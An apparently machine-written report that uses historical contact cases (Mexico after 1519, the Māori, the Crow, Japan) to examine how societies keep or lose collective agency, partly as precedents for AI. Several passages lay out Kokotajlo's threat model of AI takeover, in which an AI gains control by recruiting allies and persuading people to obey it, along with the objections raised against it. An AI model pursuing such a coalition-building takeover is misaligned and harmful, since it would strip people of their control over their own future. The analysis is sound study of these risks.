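# How societies keep or lose collective agency when far more advanced technology arrives suddenly

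## The question, the terms and the cases

In July 1853 American warships, two of them steam-powered, anchored near Edo, the seat of Japan's military government, with a demand that the country open its ports. Over the next half-century Japanese leaders rebuilt the army, the schools and the legal system partly on foreign models, and Japan continued to govern itself. The Crow, a bison-hunting people of the northern Great Plains, faced the same industrial power in the same decades. By the mid-1880s the bison were gone, the US government had confined the Crow to a reservation, and federal agents there made many of the decisions the Crow had made for themselves.

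Both are contact cases, meaning documented episodes in which technology far beyond a society's own arrived from outside within about a generation. Some of these societies kept the ability to act together, and others lost most of it. It is still disputed which institutions made the difference and how much was due to luck or the newcomers' intentions.

Writers on AI have used such episodes as precedents for meeting a more capable power. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) uses the conquistadors to argue that a small force with a modest lead can overrun a far larger society. Francisco Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* compares humanity facing AI to the Aztecs or the Māori just before contact. In a summer 2026 letter, the editors of the magazine *The Point* drew on the Crow to describe a slower danger, that people might live on while the concepts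 that guide their lives stop making sense. This is similar to what AI researchers call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

### Collective agency

Collective agency is a group's ability to reach decisions its members accept as binding, carry them out, and so shape its own future. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, analyses a close relative, the agency that people exercise when they combine to pursue shared goals across varied situations. He explains it with an example that falls short. Strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They act together, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done with a life raft to hand, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A church, a club or a state has procedures for working out what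 to do as circumstances change. It also has a recognised voice, and it can make commitments and honour them. (Philosophers also dispute whether acting together can be explained entirely in terms of individual agency, a debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* surveys. The historical cases do not turn on it.)

Pettit adds that a group can adjust reliably only within the range of situations it is organised to cope with. The arrival of foreign guns or a settler state may lie outside that range. A society can then have working councils, respected chiefs and settled law but no suitable procedure for responding.

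Agency of this kind comes in degrees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) places humanity's effective agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and allows it to change over time. In the paper's sense, people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component of their infrastructure. The paper treats permanent loss separately, because it requires both that people lose their influence and that they have no realistic way to restore it. The same distinction matters in historical cases, since a people under foreign administration in 1890 may be running its own schools in 1990. Any claim that it "lost" its agency should therefore include a date.

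Collective agency is easy to confuse with three other things, the first of which is individual welfare. People can grow healthier and richer under an administration in which they have no say, and a self-governing community can be poor. Researchers in Canada and the United States have studied whether communities that govern themselves also do better in other ways, which they could not test if the definition of agency already included doing well.

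Collective agency also differs from survival as a people. Charles Taylor (2007) reviewed *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book about the Crow, in *A Different Kind of Courage*. He stressed that the subject was not genocide, since many Crow survived but lost their way of life. A people can keep its families, name and language while others decide where it lives and what its children learn. It can also lose a large share of its members and still make its own decisions.

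The power of a ruling elite is harder to separate from collective agency. Pettit holds that members of a group agent must go along with it intentionally but need not do so willingly, like a worker who joins an exploitative firm because the alternative is starvation. By that standard, a state that rules through fear is a group agent. Collective agency as defined above is a stricter standard, because members must accept decisions as binding, and complying because refusal is dangerous is not acceptance. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, partly because historians seldom know what commoners thought of their rulers' decisions. A ruler's presence on the throne is little evidence either way. In Kokotajlo's summary of the conquest of Mexico, the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and for a time ruled the capital through him.

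### Technological discontinuity, and why speed matters

In this report, a technological discontinuity is the arrival, within about a generation, of technology far beyond what a society could have made or foreseen. AI forecasters use the phrase differently. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. By this measure, a jump in computer chess in 2007 was equal to a little over five years of progress. The same group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events each equal to more than a century of progress.

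Those figures compare a technology with the past record of the field that produced it. A tool that is old elsewhere can still be a discontinuity for a society that receives it. European smiths had worked steel for many centuries before steel axes reached Cape York, in the far north of Australia.

Business research offers a closer parallel. The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* describes Tushman and Anderson's 1986 proposal that firms differ in their capacity to innovate depending on whether an innovation enhances or destroys the competences of established companies. A society's competences include those of hunters, judges, priests and parents, and a single imported technology can strengthen some and make others worthless.

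The speed of change may matter as much as the size of the technological gap. Karl Polanyi, the Austro-Hungarian economist and sociologist, distinguished the direction of change, which societies often cannot choose, from its rate, which they sometimes can. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), a commentary on his book *The Great Transformation*, notes that scholars of international political economy seldom take up the idea. Polanyi's example was the enclosure of English fields for sheep pasture in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. The Crown never stopped enclosure, but Polanyi argued that it slowed the process enough for people who had lost their land to find other ways of living, and that at full speed the same change might have ruined the country. What mattered to him was the pace of change relative to the pace at which people could adjust.

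A generation is a sensible unit for that comparison because it is roughly the time a society takes to raise children for a different life. If change is slower, young people grow up with the new tool while their elders still hold authority, but if it is faster, the people who must decide what to do about the tool have never learned to use it. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum post about Mexico, New Zealand and Australia, similarly argues that outcomes were probably worst where outsiders both came early on to settle or conquer, which left few chances to trade, learn and copy, and brought diseases to which the population had little resistance.

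The size of the technological gap still matters. Michaud, a retired American diplomat who has written on how humans might respond to contact with extraterrestrials, used America's encounter with Japan as a model of meeting a civilisation that is not vastly more advanced. Japan in 1853 already had a large literate population and a dense network of officials. It fared better than the Crow, but it also faced a smaller gap, so comparing the two is not a clean test of the effect of choices or institutions.

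### The three tests

The same three tests apply to every case.

The evidence for **who decides** is fairly concrete. It includes who declares war, allots land, punishes offences and signs agreements, and whether other people comply. Outsiders sometimes assumed that a society without a single chief had no government, so the test has to cover assemblies, kin groups and councils of elders as well as kings. It also has to cover the power to refuse, because a council that may discuss a railway but not reject it has lost some of its power to decide, even if it meets as often as before.

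**Control of the material base** means control of the land, food, income or energy that a group's independence depends on. Whoever has it can often overrule the group's decisions without force, by withholding rations or calling in a debt. Legal rights matter as much as possession, since people may live on and work land that somebody else has the right to sell.

**Whether shared roles and standards still make sense.** Taylor borrows an illustration from Lear. A customer who orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead is disappointed, but still knows what ordering is. In a future without restaurants, nothing anyone did could count as placing an order. Roles such as chief or warrior, and standards such as courage, can lose their meaning in the same way, and then people cannot even attempt what used to earn them respect.

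The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear wavers between claiming that a way of life became impossible and claiming that it became unintelligible. The difference matters because people who can no longer do something may still know what it meant, and may teach it or revive it in another form. Historians can also check whether a way of life became impossible by looking for evidence such as a law or a vanished herd. The evidence that it became unintelligible is mainly what people said about their lives, so unintelligibility is the hardest of the tests to apply.

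A society can pass one test and fail another. For example, if a fishing village's assembly still settles every dispute but a distant creditor owns all the boats, the village decides for itself but does not control its material base.

### The cases

The cases had to have records good enough to apply the tests. They also had to vary in outcome, since a list of disasters could not show what distinguishes a disaster from an escape, and in the kind of contact, from conquest and reform under threat to the loss of a livelihood and the voluntary adoption of a tool. Kokotajlo instead chose three successful conquests, those of Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. These suit his question, which is whether a small force can win at all, but are much less useful for understanding how a weaker society might keep its collective agency.

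| Place and people | Date | Technology | Type of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico: the Aztec empire and its neighbours | 1519–1521 | Horses, cannon, steel armour | Conquest |
| New Zealand: Māori | From the early 1800s | Muskets | Trade, then treaty and settlement |
| Japan | From 1853 | Steam warships, modern artillery | Reform under threat |
| Hawaiʻi | From 1778 | Ocean-going ships, firearms | Trade and missions, then reform under threat |
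| Tonga | Mainly the 1800s | Ocean-going ships, firearms | Trade and missions, then reform under threat |
| Great Plains: Crow | Mid-1800s to the 1880s | Railways, repeating rifles | Loss of livelihood |
| Cape York: Yir Yoront | Early 1900s | Steel axes | Trade and mission gifts |
| Lapland: Sámi reindeer herders | 1960s | Snowmobiles | Voluntary adoption |
| Canada: First Nations | Late 1900s | Industrial economy and state services | Long-settled state rule |

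The Canadian row differs from the rest because it covers many communities long after first contact. It is useful because researchers could compare those communities with one another. Nine rows are also too few for statistics, and societies that disappeared early left little to study.

### Reading the sources

"More advanced" here refers only to a society's tools. Kokotajlo puts the population of Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, at more than 200,000 when Cortés arrived, which made it one of the largest cities in the world. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, which the Aztecs lacked. European newcomers often judged other peoples' minds inferior because of their equipment or writing, and used that judgement to justify forced labour.

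Outsiders also wrote many of the surviving records. Much of what philosophers say about the Crow comes from the chief Plenty Coups, who told his life story to Frank B. Linderman, a white writer. According to The Point, the remark Lear built his book on comes from an author's note at the end of Linderman's biography of the chief. Taylor places the conversation in the late 1920s, about four decades after the events. Linderman may have reported it faithfully, but he chose the questions and the English words.

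The essays that use these cases to discuss AI need even more caution, as their writers readily admit. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the conquests in detail, though he later read three long books on them and stood by his conclusions. The forum post on colonisation started from a novel about the Aztecs and conversations with AI models. Both essays raise useful questions, but they are weak evidence about the sixteenth century.

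The largest difficulty is that technology rarely came alone. *The Aztec empire's collapse shows why ruling through coercion and force fails* (2026) recounts that Aztec emissaries travelled west in 1520 to warn the ruler of the Tarascan kingdom about the Spaniards, but he had recently died, most likely of smallpox that the Spaniards had brought. How much weight to give disease is disputed. Kokotajlo at first conceded to critics that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after more reading, and he points out that plague played no part in Afonso's victories. According to the forum post, the Aztecs' long-run prospects were very slim, largely because of disease.

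Settlement and deliberate policy also make it harder to isolate the effects of technology. Traders who want a port leave a society more room to make its own choices than farmers who want its land. Intertribal warfare ended on the Crow reservation because the authorities outlawed it, and no rifle or railway could have ended it alone. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés handing all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly, and going home, and doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. Cases of voluntary adoption are valuable because they come closer to showing what a technology does without an invader. The closest example is Lapland, where reindeer herders took up the snowmobile without an accompanying army or epidemic.

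## Mexico after 1519: the empire fell and the town governments survived

Central Mexico faced both an invading army and an epidemic. Eleven Spanish ships under Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf Coast on 22 April 1519, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*, and smallpox followed a year later. The Mexica of Tenochtitlan led the tribute-collecting empire now called Aztec, which ended when the city fell in August 1521. Many of the small states under the empire survived and kept much of their nobility and their habits of government. Their clerks recorded town business in Nahuatl, the main language of the region, until about 1800.

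### Moctezuma's choices

The Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, and his advisers had some warning, because another Spanish captain had landed on the coast in 1518. The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Mexica saw the gap in technology at once and responded to it shrewdly. Kokotajlo, who read more about the conquest after his essay appeared, was surprised by how good the Mexica's intelligence about Cortés had been from the start. But they had no way of learning how many more Spaniards would come. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* notes that they also couldn't know what political authority Cortés and his men represented. Cortés was already disobeying his licence, which, according to McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995), allowed him only to explore and to bring back captives to work in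 Cuba. No one in Mexico could have foreseen the smallpox either, which had broken out on Hispaniola in December 1518 and killed a third of the island's remaining native people within six months.

Every course open to Moctezuma carried a serious risk. An attack near the coast might fail in front of subject peoples who resented paying tribute, and if it succeeded, a larger expedition might come to avenge the dead. Gifts might satisfy the Spaniards or show them how much there was to take. Leaving them alone gave them time to find the empire's enemies, and they won over the Totonacs near the coast and then Tlaxcala, an independent state inland that had long been hostile to the Mexica. Admitting them to Tenochtitlan would bring them within reach of the ruler, but also onto an island in a lake, where the Mexica could surround them.

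Moctezuma admitted the Spaniards to Tenochtitlan in November 1519. They took him captive and, by their own account, gave orders through him for some months. In the spring of 1520, while Cortés was at the coast confronting a rival Spanish force, the men he had left in the city attacked warriors dancing at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the uprising. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out, and the Mexica under a new ruler, Cuitlahuac, nearly annihilated them. Admitting the Spaniards therefore came close to destroying the expedition, though in hindsight it looks like the worst choice.

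Nobody knows how Moctezuma arrived at it. Cortés's letters are the only documents certainly written at the time by someone who was there, and the earliest surviving Nahuatl accounts date from the 1540s. The best known of the later accounts, Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, describes a ruler paralysed by omens who took Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl. Townsend gives several reasons to discount it. Its compilers interviewed old men who had probably been young warriors in 1520, with no access to the ruler's inner circle. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. No text before the 1560s contains the complete story of the god's return.

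### Why Tenochtitlan fell

Guns were probably the least important of the Spaniards' main weapons. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from 2020, Kokotajlo notes that their firearms took about two minutes to reload. He also notes that many of the men swapped their metal armour for local cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Matthew Restall, a leading historian of the conquest, thinks the long steel sword mattered more than guns or horses. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agreed about the sword but found Restall too ready to dispute the superiority of Spanish weaponry. Kokotajlo ranked horses first, and came to think that the small warships the Spaniards built on the lake may have been necessary for victory.

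Townsend counts ships, navigation and printing as part of the technological advantage, along with weapons. Even a complete victory by Moctezuma would only have delayed the Spaniards, because they could ship in another army from Cuba and the Mexica had no means of attacking Cuba. Restall warns against going so far as to say that weaponry explains everything, an idea he calls "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth" in a passage quoted by the study guide SuperSummary. He prefers a combination of five factors, starting with disease.

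Most of the attackers were Indigenous. Kokotajlo puts their share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. He has since criticised his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often sought the alliance themselves. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent books, Dyck (2024) reports that the historian Stefan Rinke similarly sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. On this view, the war brought down Tenochtitlan but did not conquer the rest of Mexico.

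The alliance could also have broken. After routing Cortés's forces in June 1520, the Mexica tried to rally the other kingdoms against the invaders, and Maxixcatzin, one of Tlaxcala's rulers, had to argue hard for staying with Cortés. If he had lost that argument, the survivors of the rout would have had nowhere safe to recover.

Smallpox came ashore with the rival Spanish force in the spring of 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. Historians dispute how many people it killed. Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, much like those in Europe at the time. McCaa checked this view against a wide range of Spanish and Nahuatl texts and rejected it. He concluded that mortality was far higher than was common in Europe, but lower than the one half reported in a much-copied chronicle.

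Smallpox killed leaders on both sides, including Cuitlahuac after eighty days in power, Maxixcatzin, and several lords of Chalco, south-east of the capital. Cuitlahuac's death weakened the empire's hold on its subject towns, because a new Mexica ruler normally secured their loyalty by raiding them and his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no opportunity to do so. Cortés detached those towns one at a time, often by diplomacy. Deaths among his own allies could increase his influence, since by his account peoples who had lost their chiefs to the disease asked him to appoint new ones.

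The seizure of Moctezuma is the cause with the weakest evidence. The story of a captive emperor governing on Spanish orders depends heavily on Cortés, who wrote to justify his disobedience to the king. In a later book discussed in The New York Review of Books, Restall calls European narratives of the conquest "mythistories", accounts based on fact that their tellers reshaped for political gain. Even if the story is true, taking Moctezuma hostage gained the Spaniards some months and ended in their rout, because the Mexica chose another ruler and fought on.

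Smallpox cannot explain the alliances of 1519, which formed before it arrived. Steel and horses did not prevent the Spaniards' disastrous defeat in June 1520. Between then and the victory of August 1521, Cortés gained ships on the lake and many more Indigenous troops, while the Mexica lost a capable ruler and many of their subject towns. Technology probably made the Spaniards valuable allies and hard to wipe out, but they needed a coalition to capture the city.

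### Kokotajlo's argument and the replies

Kokotajlo argued against the assumption that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take control. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The newcomer wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next battle. People join partly because they expect others to, so a newcomer who looks like a natural leader can quickly build a large following from a small one.

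One reader replied that Old World disease did more than technology or strategy to overthrow the American empires. He argued that if nine tenths of a people die, the chain of command collapses and little of the civilisation is left to resist. Kokotajlo answered that the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over, that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Cortés had made much progress before it arrived. After reading a nineteenth-century history of the conquest, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic above 10 per cent and possibly above 50.

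Both men used too high a figure. The native population fell by roughly nine tenths over a century of repeated epidemics, and McCaa's estimate for 1520 is less than half. The reader's point about command is still good at the lower figure. Kokotajlo thought Cuauhtémoc seemed as competent as Cuitlahuac, but Cuauhtémoc lacked the time to make subject towns obey him. The odds are guesswork, and they rely on William Hickling Prescott, who told the story as one of bold Europeans acting and Indigenous people reacting. Dyck says historians are now trying to abandon that approach.

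In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a commenter citing Restall raised a different objection, that Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples who were looking for allies against one another. The Spaniards also left most local rulers in place for years and reused the existing systems of tribute and labour. Kokotajlo saw no conflict with his model, since he had always said that the conquistadors grew strong by recruiting. Another critic denied that the Spaniards had fully conquered Mexico, because most people remained outside their direct control until much later. Kokotajlo thought the important date was when it became too late to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences took a century to arrive.

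That answer is reasonable for the empire. But his claim that the conquistadors defeated empires four orders of magnitude bigger than themselves still fails, because the comparison leaves out nearly everyone who fought on their side. A small group of Spaniards ended up in power after a war between large Indigenous states. The conquest is a good precedent for a minority gaining control of a coalition, but a poor one for a small force overpowering a whole society.

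### The altepetl and its council

Restall also calls the completeness of the conquest a myth, and the survival of local government in central Mexico supports him. James Lockhart's *The Nahuas after the conquest*, a history of the region's Nahuatl speakers over three centuries, places the altepetl ahead of every other subject. An altepetl was a small state, about the size of a city-state, with its own territory, sense of ethnic identity and dynastic ruler, called the tlatoani.

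In *Postconquest Nahua Society and Concepts Viewed Through Nahuatl Writings*, Lockhart found from Nahuatl documents that each altepetl was a set of equal parts, rather than the capital with subject villages that the Spaniards took it for. There were often two, four or eight parts, each with its own land and leaders, and they took turns, in a fixed order, to supply labour and perform other duties. This arrangement did not need an empire above it and could outlast a change of ruler.

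The Spanish built their rule on these units. The authorities first granted the tribute and labour of an altepetl to a single Spaniard (an encomienda), and the same unit typically then became a parish. From the 1540s it acquired a governor and a cabildo, a town council on the Spanish model. Councillors in Spain mainly represented powerful families, but the Nahuas tied each seat to one of the altepetl's constituent parts, so an old principle of representation continued under Spanish titles. Lockhart calls this "Double Mistaken Identity", because each side assumed its own understanding of the institution prevailed. He adds that Spanish officials had little choice but to build on the altepetl, since their attempts to set up the same institutions failed where nothing like it existed.

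The best evidence of how such a council worked comes from the minutes of Tlaxcala's council, collected in *The Tlaxcalan actas* (Lockhart, Berdan and Anderson 1986). They are the only Nahuatl minutes of their kind known to exist and are fullest for 1547 to 1567. Tlaxcala was a union of four altepetl. The Spaniards' first design for its government ignored this and caused internal strife, so a reorganisation in 1545 gave each altepetl one judge, three annual councillors and a permanent seat for its tlatoani. The governorship rotated through all four in eight years.

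*Complex municipalities* (Lockhart, 1992) shows how far the Tlaxcalans carried this principle. Notaries, market supervisors and labour duty all rotated. The city kept its money in one chest but divided it into four separately managed funds. The council also ran inns, owned a flock of sheep, and hired or partnered with Spaniards to manage its farming ventures. Its members never settled how to combine unified management with four-way representation. They would appoint fewer officials for the sake of unity, then appoint more when the four parts were dissatisfied. Even so, the union held together into the seventeenth century and beyond.

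### What Tlaxcala's alliance was worth

Tlaxcala came out of the war better placed than most. The benefits usually attributed to its alliance with the Spanish include some relief from tribute, better positions under Spanish rule and the right to bear arms. Lockhart reports that other towns in the sixteenth century resented the Tlaxcalans for getting all the credit for what everyone else had also done, rather than for being traitors.

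Tlaxcala constantly had to defend these privileges. Its council still had to deal with a Spanish district officer, the corregidor, and still organised a maize tax. Council members often travelled to Mexico City to plead with the viceroy, fight lawsuits and have their own appointments confirmed. In 1562 they sent four delegates to Spain, one from each altepetl. The governor and the four tlatoque (the plural of tlatoani) once decided to defy the corregidor over the collection of tribute. Tlaxcala therefore kept some leverage after the war, but less than it had while Cortés still needed an army, because it now had to petition the Crown, which could grant or ignore its requests.

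A town without Tlaxcala's standing had less protection. In Tulancingo, north-east of Mexico City, two councils agreed in 1582 to share the cost of a church bell, and officials from one council borrowed the money from a Spaniard. That council repaid its half, but the other did not. The Spanish magistrate jailed several officials of the council that had borrowed the money. When members of the other council admitted that the remaining debt was theirs, he jailed some of them too and released nobody.

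Over the longer term, population loss, which continued well into the seventeenth century, did more damage than any single official. At first it eased pressure on land, because there were fewer people to feed and still few Spaniards. But it also left fewer people to meet the demands of a growing Spanish population. Spanish authorities forced scattered households into compact towns, chiefly in the 1550s and again around 1600, which disrupted local units and freed land for others to claim. By the later seventeenth century Spaniards wanted that land, and many towns could not produce documents proving they owned it.

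Town councils also lost some of their usefulness. For decades they had supplied Spanish employers with work parties, but by the mid-seventeenth century individual Nahuas were hiring themselves out for wages, and the councils were less and less able to deliver labourers on demand. Many large altepetl also split into their component parts. Lockhart sees this as more than decay, because the parts campaigned hard for independence and were following a tendency that predated the conquest.

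### The three tests

The empire failed the first two tests outright. After August 1521 no Mexica ruler could make war or command another state, and the tribute that had supported Tenochtitlan went to Spaniards. For the peoples who had paid it, one overlord replaced another, and Rinke thinks some of them lived better for a time.

It is harder to tell whether roles and standards still made sense to the imperial elite, but the omens of the conquest in the Florentine Codex are some evidence. The young men who wrote down the Nahuatl text were sons and grandsons of Tenochtitlan's priests and nobles, the class that was supposed to foresee such events. Townsend suggests that they needed a version of the conquest in which their elders had read the signs correctly. If she is right, these men still cared enough about the old standard of priestly knowledge, a generation later, to explain away their elders'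 failure to meet it.

Town councils jailed thieves, allotted land, raised taxes and ran markets, but they could not refuse Spanish rule and needed the viceroy's approval to take office. Not everyone in a town had a say. Tlaxcala's 220 electors, for example, were nobles. Townspeople also did not always accept their officials' decisions as binding. In 1570 a group of painters in Tulancingo took their own town officials to the Spanish magistrate for withholding their pay. The officials seem to have regarded the work as a duty owed to the altepetl.

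Indigenous people as a whole held less land over time as Spanish estates grew, although Nahua families went on farming scattered plots of native crops throughout the colonial period.

The towns did best on the third test. Townspeople often called the new governor "tlatoani" even when he did not belong to the ruling family. Lockhart retells a case from the village of San Miguel Tocuillan, late in the sixteenth century, in which a woman named Ana asked for a plot to build a house on. Her brother, a councillor, fetched his colleagues, and she gave them tortillas and pulque, a drink made from the maguey plant, before making her request. They agreed, walked to the site, measured it and declared it hers. The councillors held Spanish titles and the village had a Catholic patron saint, but people had also sealed land transfers with a feast before the conquest. Ana promised to burn candles and incense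 for San Miguel because the land belonged to him.

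## Māori and the British Crown: guns, a treaty and the loss of land

Māori had about seventy years of contact with Europeans between James Cook's first visit in 1769 and Britain's claim of sovereignty over New Zealand in 1840. For most of that time, few Europeans lived there, and those who did depended on Māori for food, labour and protection. Māori lived in independent clans (hapū), linked by descent into tribes (iwi), and each clan could try out the newcomers' goods and decide what to keep.

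### Trade and the Musket Wars

By 1803 Māori were growing so many potatoes that whaling ships could buy them by the tonne, according to *Early trade with Pākehā* in Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia. (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent.) Trade in pigs, timber and flax followed, and many young men became sailors, often because their chiefs sent them. Clans organised the new work in much the same way as before. Missionaries taught reading, and by 1840 their printer, William Colenso, had produced more than 74,000 books and pamphlets, according to the government history site NZHistory. Historians are less sure how well people could read them.

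Muskets were poor weapons at first. In 1807 a Ngāpuhi war party from the far north carried a few into battle against Ngāti Whātua, whose commander told his men to drop to the ground, let the volley pass over them and charge before the enemy could reload. Hongi Hika, who survived the defeat, decided that Ngāpuhi needed far more guns, according to RNZ's public-radio history *The Musket Wars*. He encouraged missionaries to settle nearby because trade would follow them, travelled to England in 1820, and collected several hundred muskets in Sydney on the way home. In 1822 his army attacked about 5,000 Waikato people sheltering at Mātakitaki, south of present-day Auckland, and up to 1,500 of them died.

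Other tribes had to arm themselves or flee. Traders asked up to 200 baskets of potatoes or 25 pigs for a single gun. War captives grew much of the food, so a successful raid helped a tribe buy guns for the next one. Some tribes put so much work into earning muskets that they could not grow enough to eat. The national museum, Te Papa, points out that each owner also needed a European supplier of powder and lead. RNZ's best guess is that 20,000 people died in the wars, out of a population of about 100,000. This includes deaths from new diseases, which the war parties probably helped to spread.

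Historians disagree about how much of this the musket caused. NZHistory summarises Angela Ballara's argument that the wars were about custom and old scores, and would have happened without muskets, though with less destruction. She and James Belich both give more weight to the potato, which fed war parties on long campaigns. But Europeans introduced the potato too, so this part of their argument only replaces one new technology with another. Ballara's argument about motives is better supported. Hongi rarely occupied the land of people he defeated. He wanted utu, the settling of debts between groups, and he named his muskets after past Ngāpuhi defeats.

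Each clan could choose whether to buy guns, but no institution could choose for all of them. A clan that declined to arm had little defence against neighbours with muskets. The worst case was on the Chatham Islands, where two mainland tribes invaded in 1835 and devastated the Moriori, who had renounced war.

Māori had ways of ending feuds and limiting violence, but these bound only particular groups. After Mātakitaki, Ngāpuhi released high-ranking captives and the two sides sealed the peace with a marriage. In 1834 a Christian convert on the East Coast, Piripi Taumata-a-Kura, imposed rules of war that protected wounded prisoners. The wars as a whole wound down mainly because nearly every tribe had muskets by the 1830s, the reason Belich gives, and had redesigned its fortified villages (pā) to withstand gunfire.

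### One treaty, two texts

Britain at first treated New Zealand as independent. In 1834 a British warship fired a 21-gun salute to the country's first flag, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014), and in 1835 northern chiefs declared that only they could make law in their territories. But British settlers kept arriving, and a private company was planning a colony. Britain sent Captain William Hobson to obtain Māori consent to a British government. NZHistory's *End of the wars* says that officials' unease about the traders who had supplied the muskets contributed to the decision.

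More than 500 Māori, nearly all of them chiefs, signed the Treaty of Waitangi during 1840. Only 39 signed a sheet in English, and the rest signed a Māori translation by the missionary Henry Williams. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* explains that the two texts differ in almost every clause.

| Part | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | The Crown will protect Māori interests, provide for British settlement and keep order | Similar aims, with more emphasis on securing tribal authority and land |
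| Article 1 | Chiefs cede sovereignty | Chiefs give the Crown kāwanatanga (governance) |
| Article 2, on possession | The Crown guarantees undisturbed possession of lands, forests and fisheries | The Crown guarantees tino rangatiratanga (full chiefly authority) over lands, villages and treasures |
| Article 2, on sales | Only the Crown may buy Māori land (pre-emption) | Chiefs agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices |
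| Article 3 | Māori gain royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Māori gain the same rights and duties as the people of England |

Williams formed "kāwanatanga" from kāwana, the Māori form of "governor". Māori knew the word kāwana from the New Testament, where Pontius Pilate was a kāwana, and from the governor of New South Wales. The 1835 declaration had used "kāwanatanga" for a function of government that others could exercise only under the chiefs' authority. A chief who heard the Māori text could reasonably conclude that he would keep control of his own people and the governor would control the Europeans.

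The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, concluded that the chiefs who first signed the treaty did not give up sovereignty (*Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840*, 2014). Britain had wanted sovereignty, but Hobson and his agents presented the treaty as giving him power over British subjects. The chiefs had asked for assurances that the governor would be their equal. The Tribunal thought Britain should have made its intentions clear because it drafted and explained the treaty.

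The finding covers only the 115 or so northern chiefs who signed that month, and the Tribunal did not say how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it now exercises. The NZ Herald notes that the finding also reversed the Tribunal's earlier statements. Te Ara's *Māori- and English-language versions* cautions that the spoken discussions may have mattered more than the exact wording. If so, the Tribunal's case is probably stronger, because officials also played down the transfer of authority when they spoke to the chiefs.

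### The King movement and the wars of the 1860s

For some years the disagreement had little effect in much of the North Island, where Māori greatly outnumbered the settlers and fed many of them. In August 1847 Symonds's official *Native Vessel Ownership Return* listed 45 Māori-owned vessels in the north of the colony and six more under construction. By the mid-1850s many communities were exporting wheat to the Australian goldfields. When the price fell early in 1856, they withheld their produce from sale, according to Meeting Place's *Pioneering Exporters* (2014).

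Withholding food gave Māori leverage only while settlers were few. Pākehā outnumbered Māori by the end of the 1850s and had their own parliament from 1854. Voters had to hold property individually, which excluded most Māori because they held land as groups.

The Crown bought 32.6 million acres for £61,847 during George Grey's first term as governor, which ended in 1853, according to a figure from Hazel Petrie's *Chiefs of Industry* quoted in Lachy Paterson's review (2007). That is nearly half the country, though most of it was in the thinly populated South Island. Buyers could often deal with any chief willing to sell, even if others with rights in the land objected.

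In 1858 tribes of the central North Island chose a king, partly to stop such sales. He was Te Wherowhero, the Waikato leader who had escaped from Mātakitaki in 1822. Wiremu Tāmihana, a warrior who had become a Christian peacemaker, did much of the organising. Chiefs placed their land under the king's mana, or authority, so that none of them could sell it alone. The movement also set up councils and magistrates and later published a newspaper. The Musket Wars had shown the harm done when each clan decided for itself, and the King movement tried to make one binding decision for many of them. But many tribes stayed out, some because they valued their ties with the Crown and others because they would not accept a king from Waikato.

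Some Māori may have withdrawn from trade as part of the refusal. Petrie attributes the decline of Māori commerce after 1856 to hostile politicians and the loss of land. Paterson finds this unconvincing because the Waikato tribes, who withdrew furthest from the market, still had most of their land when they did so. He thinks their reasons were probably political.

War began in Taranaki in March 1860, after Governor Thomas Gore Browne bought land at Waitara from a minor chief over the objections of a senior one, Wiremu Kīngi. The King movement existed to prevent sales like this, and some of its supporters went to help Kīngi. In July 1863 Grey, governor again, invaded Waikato.

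The Crown's forces peaked at more than 12,000 men, several times what the Māori king's supporters could put in the field at once. They were also full-time soldiers, whereas Māori fighters had crops to plant. Even so, Māori fortifications allowed small garrisons to inflict embarrassing defeats. The Crown also relied heavily on Māori allies, and RNZ traces many of those alliances to rivalries from the Musket Wars.

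The government then confiscated about 1.2 million acres in Waikato, some of it from people who had not fought. Te Wherowhero's son Tāwhiao, the second king, withdrew south to what became known as the King Country and kept most Europeans out until the 1880s. The movement still has a monarch, but it failed to protect the land of the people who had done most to build it.

### The Native Land Court

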